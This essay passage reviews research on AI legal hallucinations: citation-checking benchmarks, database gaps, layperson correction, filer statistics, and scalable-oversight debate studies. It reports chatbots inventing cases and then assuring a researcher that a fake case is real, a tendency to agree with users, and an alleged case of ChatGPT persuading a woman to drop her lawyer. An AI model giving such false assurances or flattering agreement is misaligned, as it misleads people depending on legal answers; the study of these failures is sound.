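A user could also ask a program to find the errors in a finished document. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, LePhantomCite. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are the model-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study that Liu and colleagues rechecked.

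They ran five models as agents on 390 of the excerpts. An agent could look up a citation in CourtListener, open the opinion, search its text or search the web. After each step, it updated a written record of whether each citation, quotation and holding was correct, false or pending. The agent had to stop after 30 steps.

Three scores describe the results:

precision = flagged passages that are false ÷ all flagged passages

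recall = false passages flagged ÷ all false passages

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and one that flags only one obvious fake has perfect precision but poor recall. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

GPT-5 had the highest recall, 84.4%, with an F1 of 55.0%. If both figures come from the same set of passages, they determine the precision:

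precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41.

The full results list 40.8%, so the figures agree. GPT-5 found most of the errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Without the tools, its recall was only 58.2% and its precision was 36.9%.

Recall varied widely between kinds of error.

| Kind of error (% found by the agent) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
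|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100 | 100 | 58.1 |
| Case name mismatch | 100 | 100 | 49.1 |
| Misquotation | 95.2 | 78.6 | 31.0 |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2 | 60.3 | 45.8 |
| Wrong page | 52.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

The perfect scores in the first row come from an easy version of the task. The researchers planted citations to reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so that they could be certain the citations were false. Chatbots usually attribute invented cases to real reporters, as ChatGPT did with *Matter of Bourguignon*, and an agent that cannot find such a case must decide whether it is invented or just missing from the database. The benchmark leaves out overruled cases and cases from the wrong jurisdiction, as does the researchers' list of errors.

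GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although a typical excerpt contains only two citations. At that pace, a brief with 40 citations would take around 300 steps. The agent reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. The researchers found that running out of steps caused 36.7% of the agent's failures to catch invented citations, mismatches and misquotations.

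Claude Code, a commercial agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, had the best F1 score, 68.8%. It found 62.8% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5, but raised far fewer false alarms, with a precision of 76.1%.

### When false citations are rare

Precision depends on the share of citations that are false. In LePhantomCite that share is about 25% (1,107 of 4,499). In most briefs it is much smaller, so false alarms outnumber correctly flagged citations.

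In 1,000 citations with the benchmark's mix, 246 would be false and 754 sound. GPT-5's recall is 84.4%, so it would find about 208 of the false ones. Its precision is 40.8%, so it would raise about 509 flags in total (208 ÷ 0.408), including 301 false alarms. It therefore flags about 40% of the sound citations (301 ÷ 754). Claude Code flags about 6% by the same calculation. If recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, precision falls quickly as errors become rarer.

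| Share of citations that are false | GPT-5's precision | Claude Code's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

Suppose that 2 of the 40 citations in a brief are false. On average, GPT-5 would find 1.7 of them and raise 15 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 1.3 and raise two or three. The estimate of 15 false alarms is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues counted flagged passages, and an agent may flag a single citation's page, quotation and holding separately.

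An unflagged citation is more informative. If 5% of citations are false at the start, about 1.3% of those GPT-5 leaves unflagged would be false, compared with about 2% of those Claude Code leaves unflagged. A lawyer with access to the opinions might accept GPT-5's false alarms because she can dismiss most of them quickly, but someone who can't look up the flagged cases might delete 15 good citations to remove two false ones.

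### When the model has the opinion

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models can check a claim against a court opinion without having to find the opinion first. Lawyers often add a short note in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". The researchers used a language model to write such notes for 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, and then to produce distorted versions. The resulting benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims. The cited decision supports a quarter of them and contradicts half, and the remaining quarter add something that is not in it. Seven models received the full opinion and one claim at a time, and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found.

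Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to extract the real notes that served as examples, which may have favoured it. Six of the seven models reached at least 90%, so a model given the right court opinion can usually determine whether that opinion supports a claim.

The models were worse at spotting claims that were missing from the decision than claims that contradicted it. Together, they marked 15.4% of the missing claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. The hardest distortion to detect was an added precedent that was relevant but that the court had never mentioned. On average the models labelled 72% of these claims correctly, and Llama only 24%. A user can catch this error without a model by searching the opinion for the precedent's name. The hardest contradicted claims were those that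 attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge or the reverse, of which the models labelled 86% correctly.

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong and found that models often relied on general legal knowledge instead of the text. One claim described an appeal as concerning "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only the section number of the traffic law, so the researchers labelled the claim as not found. This label is strict, because a lawyer would probably accept a correct description of the statute, but a model that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong.

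The models rarely all made the same mistake. At least three of them failed on 8.5% of the claims, and all seven failed on only eight claims. Asking a second model is therefore more useful when both are given the text of the opinion than when both answer from memory.

### Paid and incomplete databases

All these checks require access to the opinion. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 per query.

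CourtListener is free, but it has gaps. It could not find 2,854 of the 27,949 citations that the researchers extracted from old briefs, or about 10%. Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Suppose that 5% of the citations in a document are invented, that CourtListener never finds an invented one, and that it misses 10% of the real ones. If a citation is missing, the chance that it is invented is

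0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34.

A case missing from CourtListener is then still more likely to be real than invented. Its absence is stronger evidence of invention if the citation is to a printed reporter, because CourtListener rarely lacks those cases.

Some of the agents mistook gaps in CourtListener's coverage for fake citations. The test excerpts contained 132 sound citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. Claude Code often searched for the opinion by other means, which can confirm that the case exists but not that its Westlaw or Lexis number is right.

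Free copies of opinions can also lack the information needed for a check. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the low scores for wrong pages. CourtListener also does not show whether a decision is still good law, so a user who relies on it can complete most of the checks but needs a citator for that one.

The first check, whether a case exists, is much easier in Canada. CanLII, a free service run by the country's law societies, covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. An Ontario tribunal remarked that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

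### Invented cases inside the databases

A search can also return the name or text of an invented case. When judges discipline a lawyer for citing one, they usually name it, and their opinion then goes into the databases. Judge Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion in *Mata*, marked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text, with live links from its citations to other invented cases. Within days, both had replaced the searchable text with an image.

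Lexis and Westlaw now place a notice above opinions that discuss unverified citations, and they aim to leave those citations unlinked. On 5 June 2026, the notice appeared on 889 opinions in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw. Both have occasionally linked an invented case to the real decision with the same citation number. The damage to case law seems small so far. UNC Law Library found only one other court that had cited *Varghese*, in an opinion about the danger of invented cases.

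The risk is greater for a person or program that treats a mention in a court document as proof. In one search described by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, in CourtListener, but it marked the case as verified after finding a federal court document that cited it. The case was real, but the same reasoning would have confirmed the invented case *Bourguignon*, because *Park v. Kim* prints its full citation. CourtListener also hosts briefs, including the one in *Jakes v. Youngblood* that misrepresents *Blackwell v. Eskin*. A mention in another document is a reason to keep looking, and the check is complete only when the user has found the opinion itself.

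## What users without legal training can and cannot correct

Anyone can look up an opinion, but judging whether it supports a chatbot's answer often takes legal knowledge. In the experiments on feedback, criticism worked best when it identified the error. Together, these points suggest a discouraging argument about users who are not lawyers:

1. To make an informed critique, a user has to see the error.
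2. A user without legal knowledge cannot see it.
3. She can therefore make only bare challenges, such as "Are you sure?"

Users without legal training can correct some of a chatbot's errors. They can supply a fact or text that the answer missed, even if they don't know that anything is wrong, and some errors are visible to anyone who looks for them. Criticism can therefore also help people who could not have managed without the chatbot.

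### Facts the user already has

For *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions*, Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2024) asked law professors and students to answer questions that people had posted on a legal advice forum. In one, a father has taken the family dog after a divorce, although it legally belongs to the mother. The writer does not mention where the family lives. The expert answered for Ontario, where a dog is personal property and a court would consider the ownership papers, who paid for the dog, who can best care for it and whom it is closest to. If a chatbot gave that answer to someone in Texas, she could improve it by telling the chatbot where she lives, without knowing how Texas law treats pets or even that it differs from Ontario's.

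She would need to realise that the place matters, and people without legal training often don't know which facts do. Legal experts have suggested that the chatbot should ask about them. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes seven online workshops held in August 2023 with 20 legal professionals, nearly all American. Each participant saw 20 realistic questions, drawn from a pool of 33, and chose two to four to work on. They decided how a chatbot should respond, with options ranging from refusing to recommending a specific action, and then discussed their choices for about half an hour.

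The discussions produced 25 considerations, including the user's location, legal sophistication and resources, and the ambiguity of the question. The experts generally preferred responses that gave information over ones that gave a legal verdict, and some wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions to draw out the relevant facts. Cheong and colleagues recorded what the experts recommended but did not test whether laypeople do better with such responses.

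An older kind of software already works this way. In *ChatGPT as an Artificial Lawyer?*, Tan, Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023) compared ChatGPT with JusticeBot, a landlord and tenant law tool that their Montreal laboratory built with Quebec's housing tribunal. They had ChatGPT make up three disputes, about unpaid rent, a pest infestation and a dog that the lease didn't allow, and describe each as a party with no legal knowledge might. They then took the disputes to both systems.

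JusticeBot leads the user through fixed questions, written by a legal expert, that bring up facts people tend to leave out, such as whether they have notified the other party or how late the rent is. ChatGPT handled ordinary language better, including typing errors, but it gave false provisions and cases. In the pest dispute, it cited article numbers close to the real ones and got key details of the law wrong. The comparison is weak evidence about either system because it used only three made-up disputes and was judged by the people who built one of the systems. Users can still easily borrow JusticeBot's method by telling any chatbot to question them before it answers.

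A user's opponent in court may gain access to what she types into a chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that a defendant could not keep his exchanges with Claude confidential. The same month, however, a federal judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT records of a woman who was representing herself.

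A user can also ask for the other side's best argument. If the Iowa shopkeeper whose chatbot told her that she could hold the landlord to his proposal asks what his lawyer would say, the reply may well mention that the proposal depended on a final lease. Her question adds no facts and identifies no error, but it does more than express doubt because it directs the model to the weak points of its answer. It also puts less pressure on the model to abandon a correct answer, since she hasn't claimed that the answer is wrong.

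### Errors that anyone can see

The second premise fails for the most common errors in court records. In the Montreal comparison, ChatGPT cited a case called *Tan v. Bailey*, 2018 ONCA 260. When the researchers asked whether it was real, ChatGPT said it was and recommended looking it up on CanLII, where that number belongs to *R. v. Jennings*. A layperson could have caught the error within a minute by following that advice instead of trusting the assurance.

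Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) relays the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 such errors, which drew on Charlotin's database. Invented citations made up 53% of the errors, false quotations 20%, and misrepresented cases 26%. Someone who only looked up each case and searched for each quotation could have found up to 73% of the errors without understanding any law. The true share is probably lower, since judges miss misrepresented cases more often than the other two kinds of error.

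A layperson can also often check short rules. Jesse Andre, a federal prisoner, asked a court in Connecticut to reopen its decision on his placement in a halfway house. Friends outside the prison used AI to prepare the motion, which claimed that Habeas Rule 7 let either party add material to the record at any stage. Judge Oliver's November 2025 order in *Andre v. Warden* quotes the rule: "the judge may direct the parties to expand the record". Anyone who compared that sentence with the motion could see that the power belongs to the judge.

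Users without legal training can also spot some contradictions. A reader who could notice the changing names in the invented *Varghese* opinion could also notice that a chatbot's answer gives her 30 days to appeal in one paragraph and 14 in another, even if she can't tell which is right. Pointing out the conflict to the model is an informed critique, but the model may resolve it by keeping the wrong number, so she still has to look up the deadline.

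Judges do not always expect this much of laypeople. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a worker sued the owner of a pizza restaurant for unpaid wages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. The worker's lawyer, David Stich, cited cases that did not exist. The owner was representing himself, and Law360 reports that Judge Hall found the danger greater because there was no adversary "capable of calling the attention of the court to the phony citations". The owner could have searched for the cases in a free database, but a person who receives a brief from a licensed lawyer may not realize he should, so the judge may be right about what usually happens.

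### Misread cases and missing points

Andre's motion also shows the limits of a layperson's checks. Oliver found at least one invented case, *Harriot v. Jamison*, and two invented quotations, but also over a dozen real cases and rules that plainly did not support the motion's claims. If a friend had removed everything that a search could not find, most of the errors would have remained.

The motion cited one real Supreme Court case, *Mayle v. Felix*, to show that courts are generous when prisoners without lawyers amend their petitions. A court can treat an amendment as if the prisoner had filed it with the original petition, which may save it from a time limit. Oliver points out that in *Mayle* the Supreme Court refused to do this for a prisoner who had no lawyer. A reader who opened the opinion would find the right subject and the right kind of prisoner, but would have to follow the reasoning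 to its result to learn that the decision went against him.

The same thing happened to Antonio Miller, a member of the armed forces who sued Colorado's tax department without a lawyer. According to the National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*, some of his citations named the wrong court, while others identified a real case but misdescribed it. One gave the opposite of the actual outcome as the holding. On 30 September 2026, Judge Nina Wang struck out the objections that contained the errors and refused to let him file corrected versions.

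A patient layperson might notice that the chatbot has reversed a case's outcome, since the outcome usually appears at the end of the opinion. The shopkeeper would find it much harder to judge whether a correctly described holding applies to her own facts. To work out whether *Chipokas* defeats her claim, she would have to know which facts Iowa courts have treated as important, and she can't learn that from one opinion.

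Omissions are even harder for users to correct, because there is no sentence to look up. An answer can leave out a filing deadline or a defence even when everything it does say is true and its citations are sound.

Even researchers tend to miss omissions. Li and colleagues tested their chatbots on 323 of the forum questions by having GPT-4 check whether each answer contradicted the expert's on a fact. GPT-4 Turbo failed this test on 4.4% of the questions and GPT-3.5 on 11.8%. GPT-3.5's rate fell to 8.3% when the researchers gave it an article from a web search, and to 8.7% when the article came from a collection of 850 sources that experts had cited. These models are obsolete, and the low rates are weak evidence of completeness. The expert answers were mostly shorter than the questions, so they contained few facts to contradict, and a chatbot could omit an important point and still pass.

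A layperson can ask the model what is missing, and it may then mention the deadline. But she cannot tell whether the second answer is complete or has only added minor points and still lacks the important one.

### Who files faulty documents

Lawyers also file invented cases, so legal knowledge is not all that matters. In October 2025, Charlotin's database contained 160 American cases with a self-represented litigant and 114 with a lawyer or paralegal, according to *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), an analysis published by Stanford. Self-represented litigants therefore made up 58% of the combined total. LawDistrict's later figure is 60%, so the split has hardly changed while both groups have grown. The number of American cases with lawyers had more than doubled to 239 by 18 February 2026, according to a court order quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations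 by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026).

The balance is different in Australia. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, written by researchers who keep a separate global database, attributes 81% of 295 Australian cases to self-represented litigants. That database also includes AI-written witness statements and real but irrelevant law, so the two shares are not strictly comparable.

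Of the 129 firms and public offices that Pfefferkorn examined, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms with two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified an AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn suggests that heavy caseloads and a lack of support make these tools attractive to small practices. Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so their 90% share does not by itself show that their lawyers are more careless than others.

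The kinds of error differ between the two groups. The table counts the 50 newest entries in an April 2026 copy of Charlotin's database. Four of these entries are from outside the United States, and one entry can contain several kinds of error.

| Filer | Entries | Invented case law | False quotations from cases | Misrepresented cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigant | 31 | 28 (90%) | 7 (23%) | 11 (35%) |
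| Lawyer | 19 | 11 (58%) | 8 (42%) | 7 (37%) |

Nearly all the self-represented litigants had cited a case that does not exist, the error that takes the least legal knowledge to find. Lawyers may more often check that a case exists and stop there, or judges may read lawyers' quotations more closely. Fifty entries are too few to settle this. In most of these filings, nobody seems to have checked whether the cited cases existed. A lack of legal expertise cannot explain this in either group, because the litigants could have looked the cases up and the lawyers had the training to do much more.

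These shares, like the database totals, do not measure an error rate. But the number of users is certainly large. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed this year in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, not counting debt collection.

### What makes people trust an answer

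Even users who could find an error need a reason to look for one. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 288 participants to test how laypeople respond to legal advice from a language model and from lawyers. In the first, only some participants were told the source of each piece of advice. Those who weren't told were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. The second experiment again withheld the source and found the same preference.

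In the third experiment, participants were asked to tell the two sources apart. They did slightly better than chance, averaging 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although participants in the other experiments had preferred the model's texts. Schneiders and colleagues measured what people said they would do about someone else's problem, not what they do about their own, and didn't ask them to find mistakes. But if the model's wording makes advice more appealing, a user is less likely to challenge it, whether or not it is right.

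Legal training helps, but only partly. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to do legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, or with no AI tool. Across six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint, both tools improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the tasks, by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

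Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI. Those who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material. These students knew what a legal memo should contain and could recognise a weak argument, yet some still passed on false statements. A layperson using the same tools may not see the same gains in quality, because she would lack that knowledge. The lesson about retrieval probably still applies to her, because anyone willing to open the sources provided can benefit from them.

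### Whether a second model can supply the expertise

A user who can't judge an answer might ask another chatbot to judge it. Researchers have studied this problem more broadly, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In an early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions after chatting with a language model that they knew to be unreliable. Some questions covered academic and professional subjects, and others were about a long text that participants had too little time to read properly. People with the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without it. Copying its answers would not have beaten the model, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

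Khan and colleagues (2024) used two opposing models instead of a single assistant in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Both models had read a story that the judge could not see. One argued for the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other argued for a wrong answer. The models could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

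Later work narrowed the result. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) again used weaker models as judges but added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) again used human judges, this time on disputed claims about COVID-19. People who followed a debate between two models judged the claims about 10% more accurately than people who consulted a single model. Debate helped people less if they began with mistaken beliefs.

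These results support asking for the opposing argument, but three features of the experiments are missing when a layperson does this with a legal question. Khan and colleagues guaranteed that one debater was right, whereas two chatbots can both defend wrong answers, such as when they argue over how to meet a legal test that no longer exists. The debaters also had the text, while chatbots without search argue from memory. Most importantly, software had verified the debaters' quotations. Without this check, a debater with the worse case could invent a passage, and the judge would have no way to know. A user can restore some of these conditions by giving both chatbots the same court opinion and searching it for every quotation they use, but she still has to find the right opinion first.

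*Booker v. U.S. Bank* shows what can happen without such checks. According to a practising lawyer's column in Mondaq (2026), a man representing himself in federal court in Connecticut consulted four AI platforms, but the court found on 5 August 2026 that his filing contained four invented citations and several false quotations. The column concludes that the tools made the problem worse, but its facts don't establish this, because it doesn't explain whether he used the platforms to check one another or to write different parts of the document. Either way, four searches in a free database could have exposed the invented citations.

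The day before, the same court had decided *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn*, in which a lawyer had used three AI tools to draft a filing that contained four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings. The lawyer received a $3,500 penalty and a referral to the state bar. The two cases fit the pattern in the table, since the layperson cited invented cases while the lawyer made subtler errors.

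Consulting more chatbots helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of four chatbots accepts 20% of invented cases as real. If their mistakes were independent, all four would accept the same invented case only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%, of the time.

Now suppose that one invented case in ten is so plausible that every chatbot accepts it, and that each chatbot accepts 11% of the rest. Each still accepts about 20% overall, but the share that all four accept rises to about 10%, some 60 times what it was before. A user who sees four chatbots agree cannot tell which of these situations she is in.

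### When imperfect help is better than none

The comparison so far has been with a correct answer or a competent lawyer, but many people have neither. Tan and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which only about 20% of legal problems from the previous three years had been resolved. A tenant who would otherwise do nothing may be better off with a chatbot that explains roughly what her landlord owes her and which tribunal to contact, even if its article numbers are wrong.

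MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that the share of federal filings made by people without lawyers has roughly doubled since the release of ChatGPT. It is disputed whether this has helped them. The Australian researchers mention two unpublished papers that found large increases in filings by self-represented Americans using AI, but no apparent change in their low win rate. MLex adds that some data show courts dismissing lawsuits drafted with AI earlier and more often than others.

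Chatbots may help more people win even if the win rate stays constant. If 1,000 people sue and 5% win, there are 50 winners. If 2,000 sue and 5% win, there are 100, and the additional 50 might never have sued without a chatbot. But the number of losers also rises from 950 to 1,900, and some of them lose more than time. The win rate also leaves out people who settled and people who used a chatbot to write a letter and never needed to sue.

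How much risk is worth taking depends on what a loss costs. Suppose that a claim brings V if it succeeds and costs C if it fails, and that its chance of success is q. Bringing it is worthwhile on average if

qV > (1 − q)C, that is, if q > C ÷ (V + C).

If a claim is worth $5,000 and losing before a tribunal costs $200 in fees and time, bringing it is worthwhile on average when the chance of success exceeds 200 ÷ 5,200, or about 4%. If losing instead means paying the winner's lawyers $15,000, the chance has to exceed 15,000 ÷ 20,000, or 75%. Mediocre advice that is well worth following in the first case could therefore be ruinous in the second.

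This is why the Australian researchers worry about appeals. Much of the increase in their Federal Court comes from people who have already lost in lower courts and tribunals, where each side usually pays its own costs. In the Federal Court, the loser often pays the other side's costs too. To decide whether to appeal, a litigant has to estimate q, which depends on whether the authorities apply to her facts. She is least able to make or check that judgement, and a chatbot that tends to agree with her is likely to put q too high. Even the cheaper forums carry some risk. A former Aldi worker relied on AI-generated arguments in the Fair Work Commission, an employment tribunal that seldom orders costs. It ordered him to pay 1,230 Australian dollars because he should have realised that his claim was bound to fail.

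Users who file false citations can also be penalised. The court that decided *Booker* warns in its *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI* that the federal rule on reasonable inquiry "applies fully" to people without lawyers. Some judges are gentler. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases of such mistakes in New York's state courts over the previous year, six of them involving self-represented litigants, and no big fines for the non-lawyers. This leniency may be fading, since at least 24 self-represented Americans had been fined by March 2026, more than half of them since December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that many of them were also vexatious litigants, people who sue repeatedly without good grounds, so an honest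 first-time user probably faces a smaller risk than the count suggests. Miller paid no fine, but the court never considered the objections it had struck out.

The access-to-justice argument is therefore strongest where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as when someone wants to understand a letter, prepare questions for a free legal clinic or find the right form. It also assumes that the person has no better help. Tenants in Quebec have JusticeBot, whose answers come from legal experts. It had more than 20,000 users within two years of its launch, though it covers little beyond housing. Others already have a lawyer. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that an insurer had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. If that is true, the chatbot replaced expert help instead of helping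 someone who had none.
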